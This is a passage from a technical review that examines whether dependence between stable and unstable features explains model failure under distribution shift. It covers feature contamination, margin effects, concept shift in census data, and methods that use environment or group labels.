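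Experimenters who know which features are stable could run a sharper comparison between two equally uneven sets of weights, one that removes only the dependence between S and V and another that removes only the dependence within S. If stable learning's explanation is right, the first set should produce nearly all the improvement. The DWR simulations and image experiments with artificial backgrounds could easily include this test.

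Finally, independent groups would need to repeat the results, because one group often chose the datasets, the way to split them and the settings of the competing methods. Peng Cui co-authored the papers on deep global balancing, DWR, SRDO and StableNet, and the work on averaging weights by Yu, He and colleagues (2025). This overlap doesn't make the results wrong.

A later application has the same limitation. In *Stable Cox regression for survival analysis under distribution shifts*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2024) apply the approach to medicine. Survival analysis predicts the time until an event such as death or relapse. Cox regression, a standard model for this, multiplies a baseline risk by exp(x·β), where x contains the patient's characteristics. Fan and colleagues argue that such models should use features that remain stable across groups of patients. Three of them, including Cui, also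 worked on StableNet.

Medical data would be a demanding test of both the method and the causal claim. Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) note in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* that clinical prediction models can lose much of their accuracy within several years. Changes in the correlations among patients' characteristics could cause this, but so could a new treatment that changes who survives. Even if a weighted model predicted better, researchers could not tell which cause was responsible unless they also measured the dependence among those characteristics.

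For images, outside groups could use DomainBed, a test suite that gives every method the same data splits and the same number of tuning attempts. NICO++, a larger successor to NICO, comes from Cui's group but is open to others. New comparisons should also include current pretrained models. StableNet's results on PACS and VLCS came from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which is mostly photographs. A model pretrained on millions of sketches and cartoons may fail less often on PACS, and for different reasons.

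## Can models fail when stable and unstable features are independent?

A model can fail under distribution shift even if its stable features S and unstable features V were independent in training, because a shift in S alone can increase its error. This refutes the strongest reading of stable learning's claim, which is that independence rules out such failure. In the worked example with Y = S², the model is a line fitted to S, with no unstable feature. Its average squared error is 0.22 when S is 0, 1 or 2 equally often. If 80% of the examples in a new environment have S = 1, where the line is furthest from the curve, the error rises to 0.38.

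A defender could narrow the claim to failures that involve V, and argue that a model learns to rely on V only because V depended on S in the training data.

### Feature contamination

*Feature Contamination* (Tianren Zhang et al., 2024) gives a counterexample to the narrower claim too. In its setting, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature j has a strength zⱼ, a random number between 0 and 1 that is independent of the label and the other strengths. A stable feature enters the input as y·zⱼ, so its sign matches the label. An unstable feature enters as zⱼ, whatever the label is. In the test data, the unstable strengths lie between −1 and 0 instead.

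This design rules out the usual explanations for failure. V is independent of both S and the label, and S predicts the label perfectly. S and V also lie in perpendicular directions of the input, so a model could ignore V without first separating it from S.

The model is a two-layer network of ReLU neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Some neurons count towards the label y = +1 and the others towards y = −1. Every training step uses a fresh batch of examples, so the data are unlimited. The loss is max(0, 1 − y·output), which is zero when the answer is correct by a margin of at least 1.

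An example changes a neuron's weights only if the neuron is active on it, meaning that its weighted sum is positive. Leaving aside examples that already have zero loss, the average push on the weight that a "+1" neuron gives to an unstable feature is proportional to

E[zⱼ · active | y = +1] − E[zⱼ · active | y = −1],

where "active" is 1 or 0. Suppose the neuron is active on 90% of the examples labelled +1 and 20% of those labelled −1, and the average strength is 0.5. If activity is unrelated to zⱼ, the push is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, so the weight on V grows although V is useless for prediction. For a "−1" neuron the classes swap roles, and its weight on V grows too. A linear neuron is always active, so its push is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

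Random starting weights bias each neuron slightly toward one class, and training strengthens the bias. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a constant fraction of the neurons become active on nearly all examples of one class and almost none of the other. Up to logarithmic factors, these neurons put as much total weight on V as on S. As the number of features grows, the training loss approaches zero but the test loss does not. The result holds even with weight decay. In a linear network, by contrast, the weights on V stay about as small as they were at the start.

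A network with two neurons shows how these weights do harm. Let s equal the label, and let the output be

ReLU(0.5s + 0.5v) − ReLU(−0.5s + 0.5v).

If v is 1 in training, the output is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the loss is zero. If v is −1 in the test data, it makes both neurons that use s inactive on every example. The output is then always 0 and the loss is 1, even though the weights on s are unchanged.

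The theorem is about loss, not accuracy. If v falls only to −0.5, the outputs are 0.25 and −0.25, which are correct but less confident. Wrong answers become likely when most neurons are inactive and small differences between the two groups determine the output's sign.

### Why weights cannot repair it

S and V are already independent here, so weighting all examples equally meets the requirement of independence weighting. Other weights would not help either. To cancel the push on the "+1" neuron above, V would have to be 4.5 times as strong, on average, in examples labelled −1 as in those labelled +1. Cancelling the push on the "−1" neurons would require the opposite. No set of weights can do both unless it gives all the weight to examples where V is zero.

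The push comes from V's average strength, which weights like SRDO's are designed to preserve. Centring the data should work better than such weights. In this setting, the stable features cancel between the two classes, so the average training input contains only unstable features. Subtracting that average gives every unstable feature a mean of zero and nearly removes the push. The theoretical example is therefore somewhat fragile, though features in the later layers of a deep network may not be centred. Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting the gradient steps to the stable features' directions, but nobody knows how to find those directions without being told which features are stable.

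The example also relies on values of V that never occur in training, which the theorems on independence weighting exclude. It relies on them because a model with almost no training loss can fail badly only if some inputs are much more common in the test data than in training. If no input is more than B times as common, the average test loss is at most B times the average training loss. But with many features, B can be enormous even when each feature's values all occur in training. If a shift makes some range of values 1.8 times as common for each of 32 independent features, B is 1.8^32, or about 150 million.

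Feature contamination thus refutes the claim that a model relies on V only when S and V are dependent. Someone could still dismiss this example because its test data fall outside the range of the training data. That objection doesn't apply to the example with Y = S², where every test value also occurs in training.

### Does contamination matter in trained networks?

Zhang and colleagues first confirmed the theory in a simulation with 32 stable and 32 unstable features. The ReLU network's training loss quickly approached zero but its test loss stayed high, whereas a linear network had low training and test loss. The effect persisted with three other activation functions, a different optimiser and a nonlinear relation between S and the label.

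They then added brick-red padding, regardless of class, to pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The features that a 32-layer network learned from these pictures differed visibly in colour from those it learned from the originals. The network therefore picked up a background that was useless for predicting the class, but this experiment did not measure whether doing so lowers accuracy.

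Their largest experiment used CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. For each CLIP model, they trained a "student" with the same architecture to reproduce CLIP's internal representation of every picture in ImageNet. They then fitted a linear classifier to each model's representations and tested it on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on five shifted versions of ImageNet, such as one made up of sketches.

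| Architecture | CLIP, ordinary | Student, ordinary | CLIP, shifted | Student, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.37% | 69.85% | 39.42% | 31.63% |
| ResNet-101 | 72.33% | 72.28% | 45.27% | 35.18% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 76.18% | 76.25% | 51.45% | 41.40% |
| ResNet-50x16 | 80.24% | 79.65% | 60.61% | 48.26% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.40% | 73.58% | 57.59% | 37.14% |

The four ResNet students match CLIP on ordinary pictures but lose 8 to 12 points on shifted ones. The ViT student is a weaker comparison because it is already worse on ordinary pictures. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the gap, since any in CLIP's representation should affect teacher and student alike.

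That argument does not account for the student's training data, which consists only of ImageNet pictures. If sheep in those pictures usually stand on grass, the student can use grass to predict the part of CLIP's representation that responds to sheep. CLIP was trained on pictures of sheep in many other places, so the student may have learned spurious correlations that CLIP did not. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from contamination.

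An experiment by Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, suggests that contamination may be weak in some practical networks. They drew a line in one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 picture, whatever its class, and changed the line's brightness at test time. A ResNet's accuracy fell by about 27 points. In a second version, they erased the rest of the picture from that channel, leaving only the line, and changing its brightness had no effect. This version closely resembles the setting of the contamination theorem, because the useless feature is in a separate part of the input. But it has only one such feature, whereas the theorem assumes almost as many unstable features as stable ones.

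Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the drop in the first version to mixing. Suppose one input is s, which equals the label, and the other is s + v, where v is 0.5 or −0.5 independently of s. Both inputs predict the label perfectly, so the maximum-margin classifier uses both:

0.8s + 0.4(s + v) = 1.2s + 0.4v.

The classifier gives V a third of the weight it gives S, although the two are independent, and it fails once v reaches 3 in the wrong direction. Least squares with unlimited data would use only S. This is a second counterexample to the claim that dependence is necessary for failure, this time with a linear model.

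Two named features can also be independent while a dependence exists elsewhere in the data. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted 99.9% of a set of cat and dog pictures blue and the rest green, with no link between colour and animal. On all-green test pictures, a ResNet's accuracy dropped by about 20 points. They trace this to the difference between the two colour channels, which looks like a normal picture in the blue images and a negative in the green ones. A pattern in this difference that indicates "dog" in almost all the training pictures therefore indicates "cat" in the test pictures. Someone who thinks failure requires dependence can fairly say that it was present here.

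### Perfect stable features and a misleading margin

The other main results from Nagarajan and colleagues concern training data in which V does depend on S. They find two mechanisms that lead a model to use V even when S predicts the label perfectly and a linear rule on S is enough. Under these conditions, neither misspecification nor missing information can be the reason.

One mechanism of failure is geometric. Let s be a score for the animal's shape, positive for dogs and negative for cats, and let v be +1 for water and −1 for land. A dog has s = 2 from the side and s = 0.5 from behind, with the signs reversed for cats. Most dogs are in water and most cats are on land, and these common pictures include both views. The few exceptions in the training set happen to show only side views.

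A maximum-margin classifier looks for the smallest coefficients that give every picture a margin of at least 1. Using shape alone, it needs a coefficient of 2 because of the pictures from behind. With both features, the binding conditions are

0.5a + b ≥ 1 for a dog from behind in water, and
2a − b ≥ 1 for a dog from the side on land,

where a is the coefficient of shape and b that of water. The smallest solution is a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, a vector of length 1 instead of 2. Water supplies the margin that the difficult pictures lack, and the exceptions are easy enough to withstand it. But a dog from behind on land gets a score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier calls it a cat.

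If the training set contained one picture of a dog from behind on land, the classifier would also have to satisfy 0.5a − b ≥ 1. The smallest solution would then be a = 2 and b = 0, so the classifier would no longer use water. Reweighting the training set cannot have this effect because it cannot add a missing picture.

Real data seem to have this geometry. Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating handwritten digits takes larger coefficients as the number of examples grows, presumably because larger samples contain more of the difficult examples. The small group of exceptions can therefore be fitted with smaller coefficients than the whole dataset. Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that the weight on V is large when this difference is large and shrinks towards zero as the difference disappears.

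The second mechanism is statistical and operates even when the maximum-margin classifier ignores V. Let s equal the label, and let v agree with it in a share p of examples. Under gradient descent on the loss exp(−y·output), starting from zero, the ratio of V's coefficient to that of S after training time t is

(A − B) / (A + B),

where A = ln(1 + 2pt) and B = ln(1 + 2qt). Here q = 1 − p is the share of examples where v disagrees with the label, and t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

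| Share of examples where V agrees with the label | t = 10 | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

The coefficient of V rises early, when all examples have similar losses and the majority dominates the average step. Later steps reduce V's relative influence but shrink as the loss falls. In this simple task the ratio stays below 1, so reversing V lowers the margin without causing errors. It would cause errors if V also became larger, or if some examples had weaker stable features.

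To isolate this mechanism in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a training set in which every picture appeared once with each value of V. They then made a second set by duplicating the pictures in which V agreed with the label until these outnumbered the rest by ten to one. With both digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the second set relied more on V. The two sets contain the same distinct pictures, so they differ in dependence but not in variety. This is a cleaner test than the one with digits on misleading backgrounds, and it confirms that dependence is one cause of failure in neural networks, which is the weakest reading.

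*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) likewise attributes the preference for unstable features to how gradient training maximises margins, even when a perfect stable feature is available. These results make the second reading, that dependence is the main cause, harder to defend. The same dependence can do a lot of harm or very little, depending on which difficult examples are present and how long training lasts.

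### Which feature does a network learn first?

A flexible network may also favour V because V is simpler. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study inputs with d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁·x₂, so it is +1 exactly when the first two coordinates differ (XOR). The third coordinate, V, agrees with the label except in a share λ of examples, and the remaining coordinates are noise. A two-layer ReLU network can represent the correct rule, and without the spurious correlation it learns that rule from only slightly more than d examples.

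V has an early advantage because it predicts the label by itself, while neither x₁ nor x₂ does so alone. The weights on V and on the correct rule both grow exponentially at first, but the rule's initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. Once V gives most examples a large margin, those examples contribute very little to later steps, which suppresses the growth of the correct rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ shrinks faster than 1 / log d, then when the network would otherwise have learned the rule, its accuracy is close to 100% on the majority and close to zero on the exceptions.

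The outcome is different when λ stays fixed. In simulations with 100 coordinates and a large enough λ, some neurons eventually learned the correct rule, while others kept using V. For a single idealised neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the time at which the correct rule overtakes V. If the rule starts with a weight of 0.01, their formula gives a training time of about 13 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 59 when 1% are, and 404 when 0.1% are. Stronger dependence therefore delays learning of the correct rule but, in this idealised case, does not prevent it.

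The inputs have the same structure as in the earlier example with Y = S₁·S₂. Weighting methods that compare pairs of features would again detect no dependence to correct, even though dependence misleads the network.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a related result for very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their parameters. In its model, the networks learn spurious features faster than stable ones early in training.

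Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, can weaken this early preference. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks with different learning rates. The datasets included coloured digits, where colour disagreed with the digit in only 2.5% of training pictures, and photographs of celebrities and birds. Across datasets and architectures, larger rates made networks rely less on the spurious feature, up to the point where training became unstable.

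Their explanation starts with a network that has already learned V. Large steps quickly make its outputs more extreme, including its wrong outputs on the exceptions, the examples where V disagrees with the label. Suppose V agrees with the label in 90% of examples, and the network predicts from V with a margin of 1. Under the logistic loss, the exceptions account for 32% of the total loss. At a margin of 5 they account for 99%, so the next steps mostly correct errors on them. Barsbey and colleagues describe this as an implicit reweighting of the data. In their experiments, the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training correlated strongly with accuracy on balanced test data, which fits the explanation but does not prove it.

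### The defender's reply

A defender of stable learning can point out that the spurious correlation is still in the data in all these latter cases, and that training determines only how strongly the model uses it. In the table of coefficient ratios, V never gets any weight if it agrees with the label half the time. In the XOR task, setting λ to one half makes V pure noise, and the network learns the correct rule. Large learning rates even appear to work by giving the exceptions more influence, much as independence weights do.

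This reply is correct, so the margin, XOR and learning-rate results are not evidence against the claim that dependence is necessary for failure. Only the cases in which S and V are independent are. But the same reasoning applies to the training procedure. With the data held fixed, a higher learning rate, longer training or one more difficult picture can remove much of the reliance on V, so the training procedure is as plausible a cause as the dependence.

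This symmetry weakens the second reading most. If accuracy falls by 20 points at one learning rate and 5 at another, with the same dependence in the data, there is no single amount of lost accuracy to attribute to dependence. Comparing dependence with other sources of failure requires specifying the model and training procedure first.

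## What if the unstable features carry information of their own?

In the examples where training led a network to use V, V added nothing to the prediction once the stable features S were known. A better model or training procedure could therefore ignore V without losing accuracy. In real data, V often does add information. Using V then improves predictions even for a perfect model, but that model fails if V's relation to the outcome later changes.

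Here, V means any feature whose relation to the outcome can change between environments. Stable learning's definition of an unstable feature, taken strictly, excludes features that carry information of their own. V may carry such information because it is an effect of the outcome, because it shares a hidden cause with the outcome, or because someone selected the examples by their outcome.

### A symptom of the disease

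Suppose half of a clinic's patients have had contact with an infected person. Of these, 80% have the disease, compared with 20% of the other patients. The disease causes fever, so 90% of sick patients have a fever, compared with 10% of healthy ones. Contact is the stable feature S, and fever is the unstable feature V.

| Contact | Fever | Share of patients | Independence weight | Share who have the disease |
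|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 37% | 0.68 | 97% |
| Yes | No | 13% | 1.92 | 31% |
| No | Yes | 13% | 1.92 | 69% |
| No | No | 37% | 0.68 | 3% |

The weights make fever equally common among patients with and without contact. They do not change the last column, because they depend only on the inputs. In both groups, the share with the disease is still 67 percentage points higher among patients with fever than among those without. Least squares therefore gives fever a coefficient of 0.67 and contact only 0.28. It gives the same coefficients without weights, because a linear model happens to fit these symmetrical numbers exactly.

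If the clinic diagnoses the disease whenever the prediction exceeds 0.5, it diagnoses everyone with a fever and nobody else, and is right 90% of the time. Suppose next winter a milder strain causes fever in only half the sick patients, while another infection causes fever in half the healthy ones. The model's accuracy falls to 50%. A rule that uses only contact is right 80% of the time in both winters.

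The earlier arithmetic, which linked spurious correlation to dependence, does not apply here. Without the assumption that V adds nothing, the formula becomes

P(y | v) = Σₛ P(y | s, v) P(s | v).

Making S and V independent replaces P(s | v) with P(s), but v remains in the other factor. So V and Y can still be correlated even if the weights remove all dependence between S and V.

### A cause that nobody recorded

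Kuang and colleagues (2018) write the outcome as a function of the stable features plus an error term, which includes any causes missing from the data. They note that if the unstable features, V, are correlated with that error term, V helps predict the outcome in one environment, but the relation may differ in another.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, explain how a hidden cause U that affects both the inputs and the outcome produces concept shift. For a discrete U,

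P(y | x) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u | x).

Even if P(y | x, u) is the same in every environment, a change in the distribution of U will change P(u | x), and so usually P(y | x). In one simulation, the outcome rises with the input in every environment, but a regression on the pooled data has a negative slope because the environments differ in their average U.

A hidden cause can also be a reason to keep V. Suppose the outcome equals U, which nobody observes, and V matches U in 90% of examples. In training, U is 1 in half the examples and 0 in the rest. A model without V always predicts 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. A model with V predicts 0.9 or 0.1, with an error of 0.09. If U is 1 in 90% of examples in a new environment, both errors stay the same, so V helps as much as before. The model with V would do worse than the one without it only if V matched U in less than 70% of examples.

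Results on real tabular data fit this argument. Reddy and colleagues compared models trained on different sets of features, using an earlier study's classification of which features cause the outcome. XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, had an average accuracy under distribution shift of 69.9% with only the clearly causal features and 77.0% with all features. However, adding only the arguably causal features raised accuracy to 76.7%, so they account for most of the gain. A neural network did slightly worse with all features than with only the causal and arguably causal ones.

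### Selecting examples by their outcome

V can become informative even if it has no causal link to anything. Suppose V is a coin toss, and the people collecting the clinic's data keep every record in which V matches the diagnosis but only one in nine of the others. V then matches the diagnosis in 90% of the kept records. The data have the same distribution as in the fever example, so independence weights fail for the same reason.

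The first simulation in Kuang and colleagues' 2018 paper had this flaw. When Kuang and colleagues instead favour examples in which V is close to f(S), as in their 2020 simulations, the chance of keeping an example depends only on its inputs, so it cancels:

P(y | s, v, kept) = P(kept | s, v) P(y | s, v) / P(kept | s, v) = P(y | s, v).

In the clinic, this would mean favouring records in which the coin toss matches contact instead of the diagnosis. With the same one-in-nine rule, the coin would match the diagnosis in 74% of the records. But 80% of patients with contact would be sick whichever way the coin fell, so the coin's coefficient would be zero. Simulations of this kind keep the assumption true by design. They can fairly test whether weighting removes the effect of dependence, but not how well it works when V carries information of its own.

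### Does colour inform about the label in Colored MNIST?

Colored MNIST is a popular test of robustness to spurious correlations. It consists of handwritten digits in two classes, coloured red or green. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, describe how to generate the data:

1. Choose one of the two digit shapes with equal probability.
2. Give the picture the label that matches its shape with probability 0.75, and the other label otherwise.
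3. Choose the colour that matches the label with probability 0.8 in one training environment, 0.9 in the other and 0.1 in the test environment.

The colour follows the noisy label, not the shape, so in training the colour helps identify the pictures whose label does not match their shape. The table shows how often the label matches the shape, calculated from these steps with equal numbers of pictures from the two training environments.

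| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with shape | 94% | 25% |
| Colour disagrees with shape | 35% | 96% |

Colour is thus still highly informative about the label once the shape is known, but its relationship with the label reverses in the test environment. This is concept shift, and colour plays the same role as fever in the clinic example. With independence weights, a linear model with shape and colour as inputs would give colour a coefficient of 0.60 and shape only 0.29. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* includes an experiment on Colored MNIST, but its theory assumes that P(Y | X) stays fixed, so the theory would not explain improved performance on the standard version of that dataset.

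Removing the label noise would make colour an unstable feature in the strict sense, because shape would then determine the label and colour could add nothing. Assigning colour by shape instead of by the noisy label would have the same effect, because the label would then match the shape in 75% of pictures whatever their colour. A result on a dataset of coloured digits is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether colour was assigned before or after the label noise was added.

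### How common is concept shift in real tables?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) made the most direct measurements in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, which introduced a benchmark called WhyShift. They used five datasets from the US census and traffic records, mostly training a model in one state or city and testing it in another. They divided each loss of accuracy into two parts by concentrating on inputs that are common in both places. They attributed the part that comes from different outcomes for the same inputs to concept shift, and the rest to changes in the inputs.

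Concept shift accounted for more than half of the accuracy loss in 87.2% of 169 pairs of places or periods in which XGBoost lost more than 8 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 80%, for the share of pairs in which concept shift was the main source of the loss. The table shows one pair from each of the seven settings.

| Task | Change | Accuracy lost | Share due to concept shift |
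|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Mobility | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health coverage | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income | Younger to older people (simulated) | 11.2 points | 0% |

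These results are strong evidence against the claim that dependence between features is the main cause of failure, at least for tabular data and shifts between places. Liu and colleagues suspect missing features are the reason. Income, for example, depends on local economic and political conditions that the census does not record. Peng Cui, a founder of stable learning, co-wrote the paper, so the finding does not come from critics of the approach.

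The shares depend on the model and on the kind of shift. XGBoost is flexible, so it should be less affected by misspecification than the linear models for which stable learning has its strongest theory. A linear model might lose more accuracy to changes in the inputs. Changes over time also gave a different result from changes in location, though the table contains only one natural example.

Liu and colleagues also examined five widely used comparisons between demographic groups. A model trained on the largest group predicted outcomes in the smallest group almost as well as the best model for that group did, which suggests that the relation between inputs and outcome was similar in both. Stable learning's assumption is therefore more plausible for such tasks, which include predicting income across sex and race. Liu and colleagues expect concept shift to be rarer in images too, because the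 person who labels a picture usually sees everything that determines the label.

Later work has found similar results, but most of it is weaker or less independent evidence. The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark to eight datasets and 172 pairs. Concept shift was again the most common kind, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested models on nine datasets from WhyShift and a similar benchmark. XGBoost and TabPFN v2, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables, were less accurate on the datasets with concept shift than on those with covariate shift. That comparison does not measure how common either kind is, and the datasets may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

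The usual measures are undefined for inputs that occur in only one of the two environments. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) instead pair each training input with nearby test inputs and compare the outcomes. They trained a neural network on 60 enzyme families to predict the temperature at which enzymes lose their structure, and tested it on 120 other families. The network failed to generalise, which they attribute to large concept shift between families.

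However, their measure can also indicate concept shift where there is none. Suppose Y = X in both environments, but X lies between 0 and 1 in training and between 2 and 3 in the test data. The paired outcomes differ by 2 on average, which the measure counts as concept shift even though the relation between X and Y has not changed. The enzyme result may therefore partly reflect extrapolation to unfamiliar inputs.

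### What can one training environment reveal?

With enough examples from one environment, we can tell whether V improves the prediction once S is known. In the clinic data, fever clearly does. We cannot tell from these data whether it will continue to help, because the same table can come from a symptom with a lasting link to the disease, a symptom whose link will change, or a biased selection of records.

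Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their example, they mix the two training environments of Colored MNIST and construct a second process that reverses the roles of the features. Colour comes first and matches the label with probability 0.85. Shape then follows the label, matching it with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other. The mixed data have the same distribution as before, but colour is now the stable feature. No algorithm that receives only inputs and labels can determine which process produced the data.

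They then built this second dataset and tested several methods on both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which requires environment labels, looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. The other methods don't need environment labels. EIIL infers environments from the errors of an ordinary model, and LfF gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong. The table gives accuracy in a test environment where the unstable feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

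| Method | Environment labels | Shape is stable (Colored MNIST) | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Each method that doesn't use environment labels does well on one dataset and badly on the other. EIIL succeeds on Colored MNIST because the ordinary model relies on the unstable feature there, but the model does not rely on it in the reversed version.

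The theorem by Lin and colleagues does not contradict the proofs by Xu and colleagues that independence weighting can identify unstable features, because those proofs assume that P(Y | X) never changes. This assumption lets stable learning avoid the impossibility result by excluding the difficult cases, including both versions of the coloured digits. A single environment is not enough to determine whether real data belong to those cases.

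### What extra information buys

Environment labels can help distinguish stable features from unstable ones. In Colored MNIST, the label matches the shape in 75% of pictures in both training environments, but it matches the colour in 80% of pictures in one and 90% in the other. In the reversed version, colour has the constant link to the label. The clinic could compare two winters and find that fever had become less informative. But if both winters had the same strain, fever would look as stable as contact. If a hidden cause changes every relation, there may be no useful stable feature, which is why Reddy and colleagues recommend learning relations specific to each environment.

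When nobody has recorded the environments, an auxiliary variable such as time or location may help to infer them. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses such a variable to split the data into groups that a single classifier fits as badly as possible, while training the model to find features that let one classifier fit all the groups well. The information has to come from outside the inputs and labels. Otherwise the algorithm could put the pictures whose shape matches the label in one group and the rest in another, which would make shape look unstable even when it is stable.

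*Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method that also uses either environment labels or auxiliary variables. Within each environment, the method gives more weight to examples with high losses, and it uses the same weights to check whether one predictor suits all the environments. In the hardest simulation, the stable feature matched the label in 80% of examples. The unstable feature matched it in 99.9% and 90% of examples in the two training environments, but in only 20% and 0.1% in the test environments, where the features were also noisier. The method's worst-group accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 60.5% for a version that checked the predictor with equal weights. Independence weighting has no theoretical basis for handling such a case, because the unstable feature is informative about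 the label even when the stable one is known.

Group labels record the value of a suspected feature for each example. With them, an analyst can weight the examples so that V is independent of the outcome rather than of S. In the clinic, sick patients without fever and healthy patients with fever would each get a weight of 5, and everyone else 0.56. Fever's coefficient would then be zero, and the model would be right 80% of the time in both winters. The weighting reduces the effective sample size to 360 for every 1,000 patients. The analyst also has to choose the right feature, because the same procedure applied to contact would remove the stable feature and keep fever.

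Even a few group labels can solve much of the tuning problem. A model that relies on fever misses every sick patient who doesn't have a fever, while a model that relies on contact identifies about 80% of them. Twenty such patients would be enough to distinguish the two models, although ordinary cross-validation selects the one that relies on fever. Some methods therefore infer groups for training but use a small set with group labels to choose their settings.

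Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, try to avoid using group labels. Their method, NSF, finds examples whose learned features are closer to another class's average than to their own class's, and treats them as the minority in which the spurious feature doesn't match the label. It gives this minority and the majority equal influence to estimate what each class would look like without the correlation, then suppresses the features that differ from this estimate and retrains the classifier. On image, text and medical data, this improved worst-group accuracy by 20% on average over ordinary training.

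NSF assumes that the spurious feature comes from biased sampling and is stronger than the stable one. In the simplified model behind its proof, the stable feature equals the label, while the spurious feature is B times as large and agrees with the label in a share ρ of examples. The method can separate the groups if

(2ρ − 1) · B² > 1.

B has to exceed about 1.12 at 90% agreement, but 2.24 at 60%. Li and colleagues point out that methods that treat simple features as spurious fail if the task changes from recognising digits to recognising colours. Their own assumption has a similar limit when labels are noisy. If shape and colour were two inputs of equal size in the example from Lin and colleagues, NSF's rule would single out pictures whose colour disagrees with the label, because colour predicts the label better. That would be right for Colored MNIST but wrong for the reversed version.

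| Method | Information beyond inputs and outcomes | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Independence weighting | None | V adds nothing once S is known |
| EIIL | None | An ordinary model relies mainly on the unstable feature |
| NSF | None | The unstable feature is stronger and comes from biased sampling |
| ZIN | An auxiliary variable | Unstable links vary with that variable, and stable ones do not |
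| IRM | Environment labels | Unstable links differ between the training environments |
| Group balancing | Group labels | Someone has named the right feature |

Domain knowledge can sometimes replace all of these. A doctor who knows that fever is an effect of the disease, and that its frequency varies with the strain, can leave it out. Doing so lowers accuracy by 10 points while the old link holds, so it is worthwhile only if that link is likely enough to change.

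With hundreds of features, an expert may not know which to examine, but labelled data from the new environment can narrow the choice. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a method that compares two datasets and attributes the change in P(Y | X) to a small set of features. On real tabular datasets, updating the model for only a few features could often recover most of the lost accuracy. An expert could then judge whether the change in each of those features is likely to last.
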